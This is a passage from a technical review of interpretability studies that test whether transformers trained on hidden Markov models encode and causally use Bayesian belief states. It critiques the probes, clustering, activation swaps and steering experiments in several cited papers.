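The benchmark's baselines limit what its probes can show. In the easy case, a linear probe on the trained networks recovers the belief with an average KL divergence of 0.0291 from the true one. The same probe on untrained networks reaches 0.0319. A baseline that sees only the last four tokens does at least as well as either.

A linear probe can recover beliefs well from an untrained transformer because of the transformer's architecture. Each token has its own random vector, and six random vectors in a space with many more dimensions almost never point in similar directions. The residual stream carries the current token's vector through every layer, so the probe can identify the token and map it to the belief that usually goes with it. Random attention weights also mix in the vectors of earlier tokens. The probe is tuned to the HMM because it was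 fitted to the true beliefs, even though this mixture isn't.

Recent tokens are enough because the effect of older tokens on the belief fades quickly. One of the transition rules in the May version keeps the process in its current state 60% of the time and otherwise moves it to one of two neighbours. Each step therefore shrinks an old token's effect to at most 60% of its previous size, even before counting the evidence from newer tokens, which leaves about 13% after four steps. The effect fades more slowly in Mess3 with x = 0.05, where the factor is 0.85 per step and 52% is left after four steps. This may be part of why Riechers and colleagues found high errors on untrained networks for Mess3, while this benchmark's probes show little difference between trained and untrained networks.

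Trained networks may rely on short histories too. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer with a single attention head on one three-state HMM. Its attention fell mostly on a few recent tokens. The network's output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens. The match improved as the window grew to about six tokens, then levelled off. This is consistent with the network computing beliefs, since the constrained belief of Piotrowski and colleagues also gives older tokens less and less weight.

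Abdullah X also tests whether the clusters follow one another as the hidden states do. K-means clustering divides the activations into four groups. Counting the transitions between groups gives an estimated transition matrix, and the benchmark measures its KL divergence from the HMM's. The error is 0.114 in the easy case, 0.221 in the medium case and 0.360 in the hard case. Training helps only in the medium case, where it does so with every seed. In the easy case, trained networks have no advantage over untrained ones because a token nearly identifies the state, so grouping activations by their latest token is enough to reproduce the transitions. In the hard case, trained networks do no better than untrained ones or randomly assigned states.

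A second set of 15 networks, trained on HMMs with a cyclic transition rule, gave errors of 0.158, 0.324 and 0.466, compared with 0.408 for random states. Abdullah X added this check after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned check, but it shows the same decline with difficulty.

### Forcing a state

State forcing, the first of the benchmark's two interventions, replaces the activation at one position with the average activation of a cluster. The score is the KL divergence of the network's output from the HMM's next-token distribution given the state that matches the cluster.

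| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.785 | 0.0393 |
| Average of the right cluster | 0.323 | 0.0223 |
| Average of a wrong cluster | 0.938 | 0.0228 |

In the easy case, inserting the right cluster removes more than half of the error, while inserting a wrong one leaves more error than making no edit. In the hard case, the right and wrong clusters give almost the same result.

The comparison with a wrong cluster matters because a drop from the unedited score is weak evidence. For a fixed target, the KL divergence of an average forecast is at most the average divergence of the separate forecasts. An average activation gives something like an average forecast, so it can lower the score regardless of which state it represents. In the May version, inserting the mean of all activations lowered the divergence from 0.196 to 0.147. Averaging can also cancel some of the network's own errors.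 In the hard case, both clusters lower the score by about 0.017, a drop that the networks' prediction errors could explain.

The 0.323 that remains in the easy case is a smaller failure than it seems, because the target assumes certainty while the cluster's average reflects the mixed beliefs of its members. About 49.1% of activations fall in the cluster that matches the true hidden state. An ideal observer's average belief in a state, across a group of inputs, equals the share of those inputs for which the process is in that state. In a typical cluster, the average probability of the matching state is therefore only about 0.49, while the target sets it to 1.

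Suppose the target is the forced state's own row of token probabilities, and each cluster's average belief gives 0.491 to its own state and splits the rest evenly among the other three. By a rough calculation, a network that used this belief perfectly would still miss the target by about 0.29 on average. That is most of the measured 0.323, so little of the error can come from the network failing to use the belief. Forcing would be a fairer test if the target were the prediction implied by the cluster's average belief, which is easy to calculate from the benchmark's exact beliefs.

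In the May version, averaging the activations of inputs with the same true hidden state gave a worse score (0.074) than averaging those of inputs in the same cluster (0.053). The network receives only tokens, which can be misleading, so inputs that share a hidden state can lead to quite different beliefs. A cluster of similar activations is more likely to contain inputs with similar beliefs.

### Swapping in real activations

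An average activation might be unlike any that the network produces. The second intervention avoids this by replacing an activation with one from another input, the donor. Some donors come from the same cluster as the original and some from a different one. Abdullah X compares how far the two kinds of swap move the output:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor from the same cluster | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
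| Donor from a different cluster | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| Gap | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.002 |

In the easy and medium cases, swapping in a donor from the same cluster hardly changes the prediction, while swapping in one from a different cluster changes it much more. In the hard case the gap almost disappears, though different-cluster swaps still have about three times the effect of same-cluster ones.

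This is less of a causal test than it sounds, because both interventions act on the output of the second layer, which is the last. Only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding follow, and both work on one position at a time, so replacing the whole vector must produce exactly the donor's prediction. The table therefore measures how much predictions differ within and between clusters, which could be computed from the unedited outputs. The results show that the clusters group inputs with similar predictions, but they would be the same however the network had arrived at those predictions.

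Forcing is slightly more informative because averaging several activations does not necessarily produce the average of their predictions. But forcing, too, tests only the last step of the computation.

### Why the clusters fail in the hard case

The poor results in the hard case could mean that the network doesn't use its beliefs, or that four clusters are a bad description of them. Abdullah X favours a smooth predictive code without four reusable regions, and the accuracy figures support this. They show how often different methods name the hidden state correctly:

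| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 55.7% | 51.7% | 38.0% |
| Linear probe on the activations | 55.1% | 51.2% | 37.0% |
| Clusters | 49.1% | 43.2% | 29.1% |

A linear probe comes within about one percentage point of the ideal at every level, so in the hard case the activations hold nearly all the available information about the state. The clusters lose most of it, reaching 29.1% when guessing at random among four states would reach 25%.

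The HMM gives no reason to expect four clusters. In the hard version, the belief moves in small steps around the middle of the simplex and seldom gets near a corner. The fourth state is a particular problem because, starting from equal probabilities, no single token makes it the most likely. K-means with four clusters will return four groups however the points are distributed. If the points form one continuous cloud, the boundaries between the groups are arbitrary, and two beliefs on either side of a boundary can be almost identical.

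Abdullah X used a sparse autoencoder to re-describe each activation as a combination of a few learned features before clustering, but transition errors rose from 0.221 to 0.258 in the medium case and from 0.360 to 0.416 in the hard one. The test used only one autoencoder, with settings fixed in advance, so it is weak evidence about other ways of finding discrete states.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks driven by random noise to produce output with the same statistics as an HMM's. Without noise, the activity settled at a single point, rather than at a separate point for each hidden state. With noise, it circled along a loop with some slow regions, and a small set of neurons pushed it from one region to the next. For HMMs whose states form a chain, going from two states to as many as five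 added no new slow regions. These networks generate sequences and don't infer beliefs, so they are only loosely comparable to networks that do. Still, the number of states in an HMM evidently needn't match the number of activity clusters in a network that has learned it.

The hard test also leaves very little for an intervention to change. If the targets are again the rows of token probabilities, a fixed forecast equal to their average has a mean divergence of only 0.017 from them. That is lower than the divergence for either the right cluster (0.0223) or the wrong one (0.0228), even though the fixed forecast ignores the state. Repeating the earlier calculation with clusters that are right 29.1% of the time gives a difference of only about 0.002 between right and wrong clusters for a network that uses its beliefs perfectly. The measured difference of 0.0005 is smaller, but either would be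 hard to tell from zero with five seeds.

So the hard case is evidence against a four-state machine inside the network, but it doesn't settle whether the network uses beliefs to predict. A better test would swap in activations for exact belief states that differ by known amounts, rather than for clusters, and check whether the size and direction of the change in the output match the HMM's formula.

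### How an edit could reach later positions

These results do not show whether the network computes new beliefs from old ones. No attention layer takes the output of layer 2 as input, so editing that output at one position does not change predictions at later positions.

An edit after layer 1 could reach later positions through the attention in layer 2, but its effect could come from either the belief or the current token that helped to form it. If the new activation comes from an input with a different current token, later predictions should change even in a network that keeps no belief and only rereads its input. The two inputs should therefore end in the same token and differ earlier.

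For Mess3 with x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, the sequences 0, 0, 1 and 2, 2, 1 both end in a 1 but lead to different beliefs, (0.540, 0.423, 0.037) and (0.037, 0.423, 0.540). An experimenter could run the sequence 0, 0, 1, 0 and replace the activation at the third position with the one from 2, 2, 1. If the model computes the belief at the fourth position by updating the belief at the third, its predicted probability of another 0 should fall from 0.72 to 0.44. If it uses the original tokens instead, the probability should stay at 0.72. A result in between would suggest that the model combines the two, or that it uses beliefs from several earlier positions, of which only one has changed.

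One would have to repeat this edit at every layer. Shai and colleagues expect the belief at each position to be spread across layers in general, so an edit to one layer may miss part of it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) works out how the effect of an edit should vary by layer and position for several algorithms. If a network tracks the state one token at a time, with the state after token t first appearing in layer t, then editing that position in a later layer doesn't change the final prediction, because the next position has already read the state.

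The architecture limits what these edits could reveal. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, show that a transformer needs a new attention layer for every step if it computes each state from the previous one. The Mess3 network of Shai and colleagues has four layers and reads ten tokens, so it can't apply Bayes' rule one token at a time along the whole sequence. It could still use beliefs in part of the computation, for example by combining partial beliefs that the first layer formed from short stretches of input.

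### The nearest experiments

No published experiment appears to have edited an intermediate layer of a transformer trained on an HMM and measured the predictions at later tokens, although there are several closely similar experiments.

Dai and colleagues ran the test closest in subject matter, on Qwen3-1.7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. They prompted it with long sequences from four-state HMMs, without further training, and replaced its activations at one or more positions with those from another sequence. Replacing only the position just before the one making the prediction had little effect. Replacing the previous four to six positions was often enough to transfer the other sequence's prediction, especially when individual tokens carried little information about the state. The model therefore uses earlier positions, but it doesn't seem to store the belief only in the most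 recent one. Replacing four to six positions also brings in traces of the other sequence's tokens, so the test can't separate a stored belief from the evidence behind it.

They also found early layers where probes decoded the belief well but edits had no effect. With noisy tokens and slowly changing states, this was true of the first three layers, even when they replaced the whole activation at the position where the model makes its prediction. This is likely because later layers could still read the unedited earlier positions and rebuild the original belief from them.

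Grant and colleagues ran nearly the experiment needed here, but on a counting task. Their two-layer transformers saw a number of tokens and had to produce the same number of responses. When they replaced the whole activation after layer 1 with one from another sequence, the model's behaviour did not change in 96.4% of trials. The figure was 94.9% in a variant with filler tokens, which prevent the model from inferring the count from position. These transformers recompute the count at each step from the tokens in their context. Belief updating in Mess3 could work the same way, because the constrained sum also takes one contribution from each token.

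In recurrent networks, which have to pass their state forward, edits to the state do carry over to later predictions. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained recurrent networks to keep a running product of permutations of five objects. Partway through training, some networks could identify which group of three contained the current product, out of 60 possible products, but not which member of the group it was. Zhang and Li found a few directions in the network's state that encoded the group. When they swapped those components between two sequences and then fed both the same further inputs, the later predictions for each sequence matched the group swapped in from the other.

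Transformers can learn to do this too, if they have enough steps. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, studied looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. Each input listed the rules of a small deterministic machine, followed by 32 symbols for it to process. The network ran 32 loops, so attention could pass the state along once for each symbol. The team took pairs of inputs that differed only in their first eight symbols. In one input's run, they replaced a single vector, at position 8 after loop 8, with the matching vector from the other input, the donor. In each of ten models, and for all 237 pairs that could show an effect, every state and output at the next 24 positions changed to the donor's.

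The fourth claim, that later updates depend on earlier beliefs, would need this kind of evidence, but here it comes from an easier setting. The machine is always in one definite state, so there is no uncertainty to track, and training used the correct states as labels, which training only on next tokens does not provide.

The same models show that a state can be decodable before it is usable. Some training methods produced networks that kept an answer readable long after computing it. In those networks, Zhou and colleagues froze each position's vector at the loop where its answer should first become readable, and accuracy at the last position fell from 100% to between 4% and 6%. Freezing each vector four loops later did not reduce accuracy. Similarly, a probe might decode a state at some layer of an HMM-trained transformer before the model can use it, so an edit that fails at that layer might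 succeed a layer or two later.

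## Tests in language models trained on text

For Mess3, researchers know the HMM, so they have the labels for fitting a probe, the correct output after any edit and the number of hidden states. They have none of these for ordinary text. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind a news article, so researchers have no true beliefs to fit a probe to. They also have no formula for what a language model should predict after someone steers it along a supposed belief direction. Text depends on many hidden variables at once, such as topic, tone and grammar, so a probe meant for one may pick up another.

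Emneby and colleagues avoided these problems in their Llama-2 test by decoding birth years, but a birth year doesn't change with each token as a belief does. Researchers have studied beliefs by planting a known hidden variable in training text, by putting samples from a known process in a prompt, and by searching a model for simplexes without knowing in advance what they would represent.

### A variable planted in the training text

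In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) created text with a hidden variable by steering the model that wrote it. This teacher model was Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The steering directions came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to express each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many respond to a recognisable kind of text. Jerpelea chose eight nearly perpendicular features that rarely occur together.

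A Markov chain with eight states arranged in a ring determined which feature to add at each token. The chain stayed in its state with probability 0.95 and moved to each of the two neighbouring states with probability 0.025, so it spent about 20 tokens in a state on average. The teacher generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens this way, and they still look like ordinary web text.

Jerpelea rebuilt the teacher's stored activations from the plain text at every token, so past steering could affect later tokens only through the words already on the page. The probability of a token therefore depends only on the text so far and the current state, which makes the exact belief calculable. The update matrices have the same form as those of an HMM, except that the token probabilities change with the text:

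T^(x)_ij = T_ij × (probability that the teacher, steered toward state j, writes x next)

An ideal observer who can run the teacher under all eight kinds of steering identifies the current state correctly 76.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer, the student, on the text alone. A second student learned from text in which the chain had the same eight states and the same chance of staying put, but could jump to any of the other seven with equal probability. Ridge probes for the exact belief, tested on new documents from the ring corpus, gave these results at the best layer:

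| | R² for the belief | Correct state |
|---|---|---|
| Student trained on the ring | 0.49 | 57.7% |
| Student trained on uniform jumps | 0.41 | 52% |
| Ideal observer | 1 | 76.2% |

A third student, trained on unsteered text, had a low R², so most of the decodable belief comes from training on steered text. This student still predicted the state more often than chance because the eight features also occur in normal writing.

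Tracking the state was as useful for the student trained on uniform jumps as for the ring student, but its data contained no ring to learn. Its R² of 0.41 therefore shows what a model can achieve by learning the eight states and how long they last. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to knowledge of the ring. If an observer is certain of the old state just before a move, the ring rule gives the new state a probability of 0.025, while the uniform rule gives it 0.05/7, or about 0.007. That ratio of 3.5 corresponds to 1.25 nats of evidence. Jerpelea estimates that each token supplies only 0.05 to 0.1 nats, so an observer who knows the ring could need roughly 12 to 25 fewer tokens.

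This advantage should appear only after the chain has moved, and the two students' probes did equally well on the part of each document before the first move. Jerpelea trained one student per corpus, so the gap of 0.08 could have come from a difference between training runs. But a student that was better for that reason would also have been ahead before the first move.

Jerpelea also tested whether the student arranges the eight states themselves in a ring, by averaging the activations for each state. In layers 9 to 11, the first two principal components put the averages in the right order, but the ring disappeared from these components when Jerpelea used only tokens before the first move. Jerpelea excluded later tokens because, just after a move, activations still carry traces of the previous state. That state is always a neighbour, so these traces alone would pull the averages into a ring.

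The ring was still present in another plane. At layer 11, a circle with the states in the correct order accounts for 38% of the variance among the eight averages. By symmetry, the average over all 2,520 ways to order eight states around a ring must be 2/7, or 29%, so the ring is a modest part of the arrangement. But the true order fits better than any other, which is unlikely to be luck, even allowing for a choice among 12 layers. For both control students, the true order ranks near the middle.

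Leaving out everything after the first move may not isolate the arrangement of the states, because the student's input doesn't establish that no move has happened yet. While state 3 is active, an ideal observer of the ring gives some probability to states 2 and 4, because the chain could have moved there, and much less to distant states. If the student represents this belief linearly, its average activation for state 3 contains a little of the directions for states 2 and 4. The eight averages would then form a ring even if the eight directions had no circular arrangement. In that case, the ring would be further evidence of belief tracking rather than a separate finding about how the model organises concepts.

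Jerpelea steered the teacher as it generated the corpus but did not intervene on the student, and describes the evidence about the ring as correlational. The study therefore supports the claims that the student represents the belief and that training plays a role, but not that the student uses the belief to predict. The same corpus would allow a good causal test. An experimenter could edit the student's belief and compare the student's output with the correct prediction, which is known for any belief b. It is the average of the eight steered teachers' predictions, weighted by the entries of bT.

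### Curved surfaces for a normal distribution

A prompt can supply ground truth without new training. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's language model Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities give a forecast for the next number. After about 100 numbers, the forecast closely matched the distribution the numbers were drawn from.

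The team recorded the activations at the commas, where the model predicts a number. They varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, then varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. The activations, plotted along their principal components, form two smooth, strongly curved bands, one for each parameter. When both parameters vary together, the activations form a curved surface. Similar shapes appear in other models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families.

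The team calls these activations beliefs about the mean and standard deviation, but little uncertainty about either remains. After 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, an ideal observer knows the mean to within about 10. The forecast for the next number also determines both parameters, so, as with Mess3, the geometry could represent a belief about hidden quantities or just the next-token prediction.

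To steer the model from a mean of 300 toward 700, the team added a fraction of the difference between the average last-layer activations for those two means. With half the difference added, the forecast should have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The mean moved to 500, but the forecast became much wider. They attribute this to the straight path between the two averages, which leaves the curve they lie on and passes through activations that represent other distributions.

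This explanation is incomplete, because a perfect forecaster could avoid the problem at the last layer. The logarithm of a normal distribution's probability for the number n is

log p(n) = nμ/σ² − n²/(2σ²) + constant

For a fixed standard deviation σ, the part of each logit that depends on n is linear in the mean μ, so averaging the logits for means of 300 and 700 gives exactly the right logits for 500, without widening the forecast. Only a normalisation and the unembedding follow the last layer, and the normalisation multiplies all the logits by a common factor. If the two end activations have similar lengths, their midpoint is shorter, so this factor would, if anything, make the forecast narrower.

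The model's forecasts must therefore differ from true normal distributions, most likely in the tails. For example, if the model never gave a number less than about 1/150 of the peak probability, its forecasts for 300 and 700 would still look nearly normal, with standard deviations of about 110. But averaging their logits would make 300 and 700 each 61% as likely as 500, instead of the 14% expected with true normal distributions, and the standard deviation would rise to about 220. This example is hypothetical, but comparing the tails of the model's actual forecasts with those of a normal distribution could test it.

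Steering along the curve worked much better. The team fitted a spline, a smooth curve, through the average activations for different means and moved the activation along it. The forecast's mean shifted toward 500 while its standard deviation stayed close to 100. However, the spline passes near the average activation from real prompts with a mean of 500, which already produces the right forecast, so success there is almost guaranteed. Fitting the spline without those prompts would make the test harder.

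The team also steered with probes. They trained a linear classifier to tell nine means apart, and its accuracy rose from 0.87 in the lowest layer to 0.99 in the highest. Adding the difference between the probe vectors for 700 and 300 again moved the forecast's standard deviation away from 100. So a probe that was right 99% of the time still gave a bad steering direction. This edit had a large but unwanted effect on the forecast, whereas the OLS edit in Mess3 had almost no effect.

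The probe vectors change gradually with the mean, and a probe that separates two nearby means works poorly on distant ones. The team used the similarities between the vectors to construct a steering direction that changes as the mean shifts. This kept the standard deviation roughly constant, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

They then tested whether the mean and the standard deviation have separate, additive effects on the activations. They added the displacement along one curve to the displacement along the other, but the result did not match the real activations for that combination of mean and standard deviation. Some mismatch is unavoidable near the output, because the formula above contains μ/σ². Raising the mean by 100 changes the coefficient of n by 0.01 when σ is 100 and by 0.04 when σ is 50, so even a perfect forecaster's logits would not be additive.

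Sarfati and colleagues tested how the model updates its forecast by raising the mean of the numbers in a prompt from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000. The model's forecast moved quickly to the new mean and became wider, then took about 300 numbers to narrow again. By then, an ideal observer who assumed that one normal distribution had produced the entire list would still estimate a mean of only 392 and a standard deviation of 196. The researchers conclude that the model is not this kind of ideal observer. It could still resemble one that expects occasional changes, as an observer of an HMM would. When the mean switched repeatedly, the model adapted faster to later switches than to earlier ones.

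*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports the same contrast between straight and curved steering on other problems, including reasoning about cyclic and sequential quantities, graphs that a language model learns from its prompt, and physical motion in a video model. Edits along the curve fitted to the activations produced outputs like those the model gives naturally, while straight edits did not. A failed straight edit in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the edited quantity.

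### Searching Gemma for simplexes

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for belief-like shapes in Gemma-2-9B without choosing a hidden variable first. He used a published SAE with 16,384 features for the model's layer 20 and grouped features whose directions lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace. For each group, he then used a second network to search for a few extreme points, or vertices, and describe every activation as a mixture of them. The mixture weights, called barycentric coordinates, are non-negative and add up to 1, like the probabilities in a belief.

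Levinson first tried the method on a small transformer trained on five parallel processes, the same mix of Mess3 and Bloch Walk used to study factored representations. The method yielded a separate group of features for each process, and the groups predicted the true beliefs with an average R² of 0.61. In Gemma, the method yielded 13 candidates, of which 11 were triangles and two had four vertices.

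Features can form a simplex without encoding a belief. Three features might each respond to a different kind of text, so that the activations spread toward three corners even though the mixture has no meaning. Levinson calls this tiling. He argues that if a group of features only tiles, its best single feature should predict the next token as well as the full set of coordinates.

He chose the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities varied most and predicted each one's log-probability with a linear model, first from the barycentric coordinates and then from each feature in the group. A group passed if the coordinates had a significantly higher R² across the 50 tokens than the best single feature. Levinson ran the test separately on activations near the vertices and on activations in the interior of the simplex. These five candidates passed at least one version:

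| Group | Features | Tokens better predicted by coordinates, near vertices | Same, in the interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% | not tested |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% | not tested |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |

Some of the differences are large enough to matter. For group 512_504, for example, the average R² in the interior was 0.441 with the coordinates and 0.307 with the best feature. The p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁵, overstate the evidence. With 50 tokens, a p-value that small means only that the coordinates did better than the best feature in every comparison, and the comparisons are not independent because they use the same passages of text.

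Passing the test also doesn't rule out tiling as firmly as Levinson suggests. A point's coordinates in a triangle contain two independent numbers, which the second network computes from all the features in the group, while the prediction it is compared with uses only one feature. Two unrelated features that each help to predict the next token could together do better than either one alone. A fairer comparison would use the best pair of features, or the group's first two principal components.

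Levinson sorted the features into random groups and kept the three that passed the same geometric screening as controls. He reports in the abstract and main text that none of them passed either version of the test, but the caption of the results table lists one as passing in the interior. The table's rows show no wins for any control in the interior, with p-values of 1.00, so the caption is probably left over from an earlier draft. The controls' win rates near the vertices also differ between two tables, at 6% and 22% for two groups in one and 2% and 16% in the other, but none of these rates is close to passing.

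The discrepancy matters because there are only three controls. If the candidate groups and random controls were equally likely to pass, and five of the 16 groups did, all three controls would still fail 29% of the time. If one control passed, the pass rates would be similar, at 33% for the controls and 38% for the candidates. The controls are also mostly larger, with 17, 47 and 51 features, compared with 4 to 26 for the candidates. In a larger group, the best single feature is chosen from more options, so the coordinates are less likely to outperform it.

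For the steering test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a description of each vertex, and Qwen-2.5-72B judged whether pieces of text matched the descriptions. Eight candidates had at least two vertices that Qwen could recognise often enough. For these, Levinson pushed Gemma's activations toward a chosen vertex, let Gemma continue the text, and had Qwen judge whether the continuation matched that vertex's description.

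The best of the eight candidates, 768_596, scored 0.419. The three random control groups scored 0.358, 0.272 and 0.150, so the best control beat the other seven candidates. The text defines the score as an average over three kinds of edit and three strengths, but the tables give each group's best combination. Choosing the best of nine combinations raises the scores of both candidates and controls, and the highest of eight candidate scores tends to exceed the highest of three control scores by chance.

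The vertices of the winning group appear to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person language. Edits between the third-person and first-person vertices succeeded 67% of the time in one direction and 43% in the other. The judge could hardly recognise the second-person vertex even in unedited text. Almost all the activity at each vertex comes from a single feature, so steering toward a vertex is close to turning up one feature. Turning up that feature can change the grammatical person of a text whether or not the model keeps a belief about it.

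Testing for a belief would mean steering to a point between the vertices and checking for an intermediate prediction. This group is a poor candidate for that test, because in the interior its coordinates had an average R² of about zero, below that of the best feature. The four groups that passed in the interior were not steered, because the judge couldn't recognise enough of their vertices. So no group in Gemma has evidence both that its mixtures help predict the next token and that editing it has the expected effect. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and says they don't establish belief tracking.

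### Hidden Markov models in the prompt

Jerpelea knew the exact beliefs but did not edit the student model. Levinson edited Gemma, for which the true beliefs were unknown. Sarfati and colleagues made edits with known targets, but only the output step came after those edits. Researchers can give a language model trained on text a prompt containing the output of a hidden Markov model (HMM). They can then calculate the exact beliefs and correct predictions, and they have many layers to edit.

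Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, credit Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) with showing that open language models form belief geometry from such prompts and use it causally. Li's team repeated the experiment on three Qwen models, each in its original and post-trained versions. Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each model read 20,000 tokens from one of six HMMs. Linear probes recovered the belief with a best-layer R² between 0.85 and 0.99, and post-training changed this R² by at most 0.05.

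The probes could also recover parts of the belief that have no effect on the next-token prediction. As with RRXOR, this is stronger evidence that the belief is present in the activations than a probe on Mess3 can give.

Steering along the probe directions changed the Qwen models' predictions both before and after post-training. Li and colleagues report only that the predictions moved. This is a weaker result than the close match with the HMM's own formula that Emneby and colleagues measured for Mess3. Dai and colleagues projected activations onto their main principal components before fitting a probe, to reduce the risk of finding directions that don't affect the predictions. They too report low-dimensional representations that drive the predictions.

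A language model might predict an HMM's output without tracking beliefs. Dai and colleagues compared 12 models with known prediction methods on 75 HMMs and found that three kinds of method came close to matching the models, though none did in every setting. Two of them predict from a fixed number of recent tokens. The third, spectral learning, estimates update matrices from the frequencies of short token sequences and applies them one token at a time, much like Bayes' rule. A model that used a long enough window would also make nearly ideal predictions, so accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which method a model uses.

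Li and colleagues show the extent to which small transformers can represent a belief without using it. They trained each network to predict the next token from HMMs with two independent hidden variables, then to choose an action, with a reward that depended on only one of the variables. Afterward, they measured how well a probe could decode the belief about the other variable, and how much the network's choices changed when the input changed only that belief.

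| Further training | Reward | Decodability, relative to before | Effect on choices, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a demonstrator | 0.693 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original predictions | 0.691 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The decodability figures are for the part of the belief that affects the next token. A probe would barely distinguish the two networks, yet one has nearly stopped using the belief in its choices. The first network kept more of its sensitivity to the belief when it predicted tokens, at 0.56 of the original level. A test of whether a model uses a belief can therefore give different results for different outputs.

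Ridge probes found the useful directions in Mess3 because those directions had high variance. Li and colleagues' results show that the ridge penalty can hide a faint signal, even when the network relies on it. In a constructed example, they shrank the part of the activations that held one belief to 3% of its size and made the later computation amplify it again, so the output stayed the same. An OLS probe still recovered the belief with an R² of 0.954, but a ridge probe's R² fell to 0.139.

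Li and colleagues found the directions for their swaps by predicting the activations from the beliefs, the alternative to probe weights that Emneby and colleagues had not tested. After reinforcement learning with a mild penalty, swapping along directions fitted to the original network transferred 78% to 88% of the effect of changing the input, compared with 94% to 97% for directions fitted to the retrained network. Training had rotated the belief's directions by 20 to 77 degrees, so a probe fitted to a base language model could fail on its assistant version even if both use the same belief.

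The team also edited a belief partway through a sequence and measured the predictions at later tokens, an experiment that had not been done on transformers trained on HMMs. Two tokens after the edit, the change in the transformers' predictions was 37% to 77% of the change expected from applying Bayes' rule to the edited belief. In recurrent networks trained on the same data, it was 99% to 104% at every distance tested. The smaller change in transformers is consistent with their partly reconstructing the original belief from the input.

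To get this effect in the transformers, Li and colleagues had to edit every layer at every position up to the chosen point, because the unedited layers and positions undid any smaller edit. Such a broad edit also replaces anything that individual tokens contribute along the belief's directions. It therefore shows that later predictions depend on those directions, but not whether the model uses a running belief or separate contributions from many tokens. Dai and colleagues' swaps in Qwen3-1.7B have the same ambiguity.
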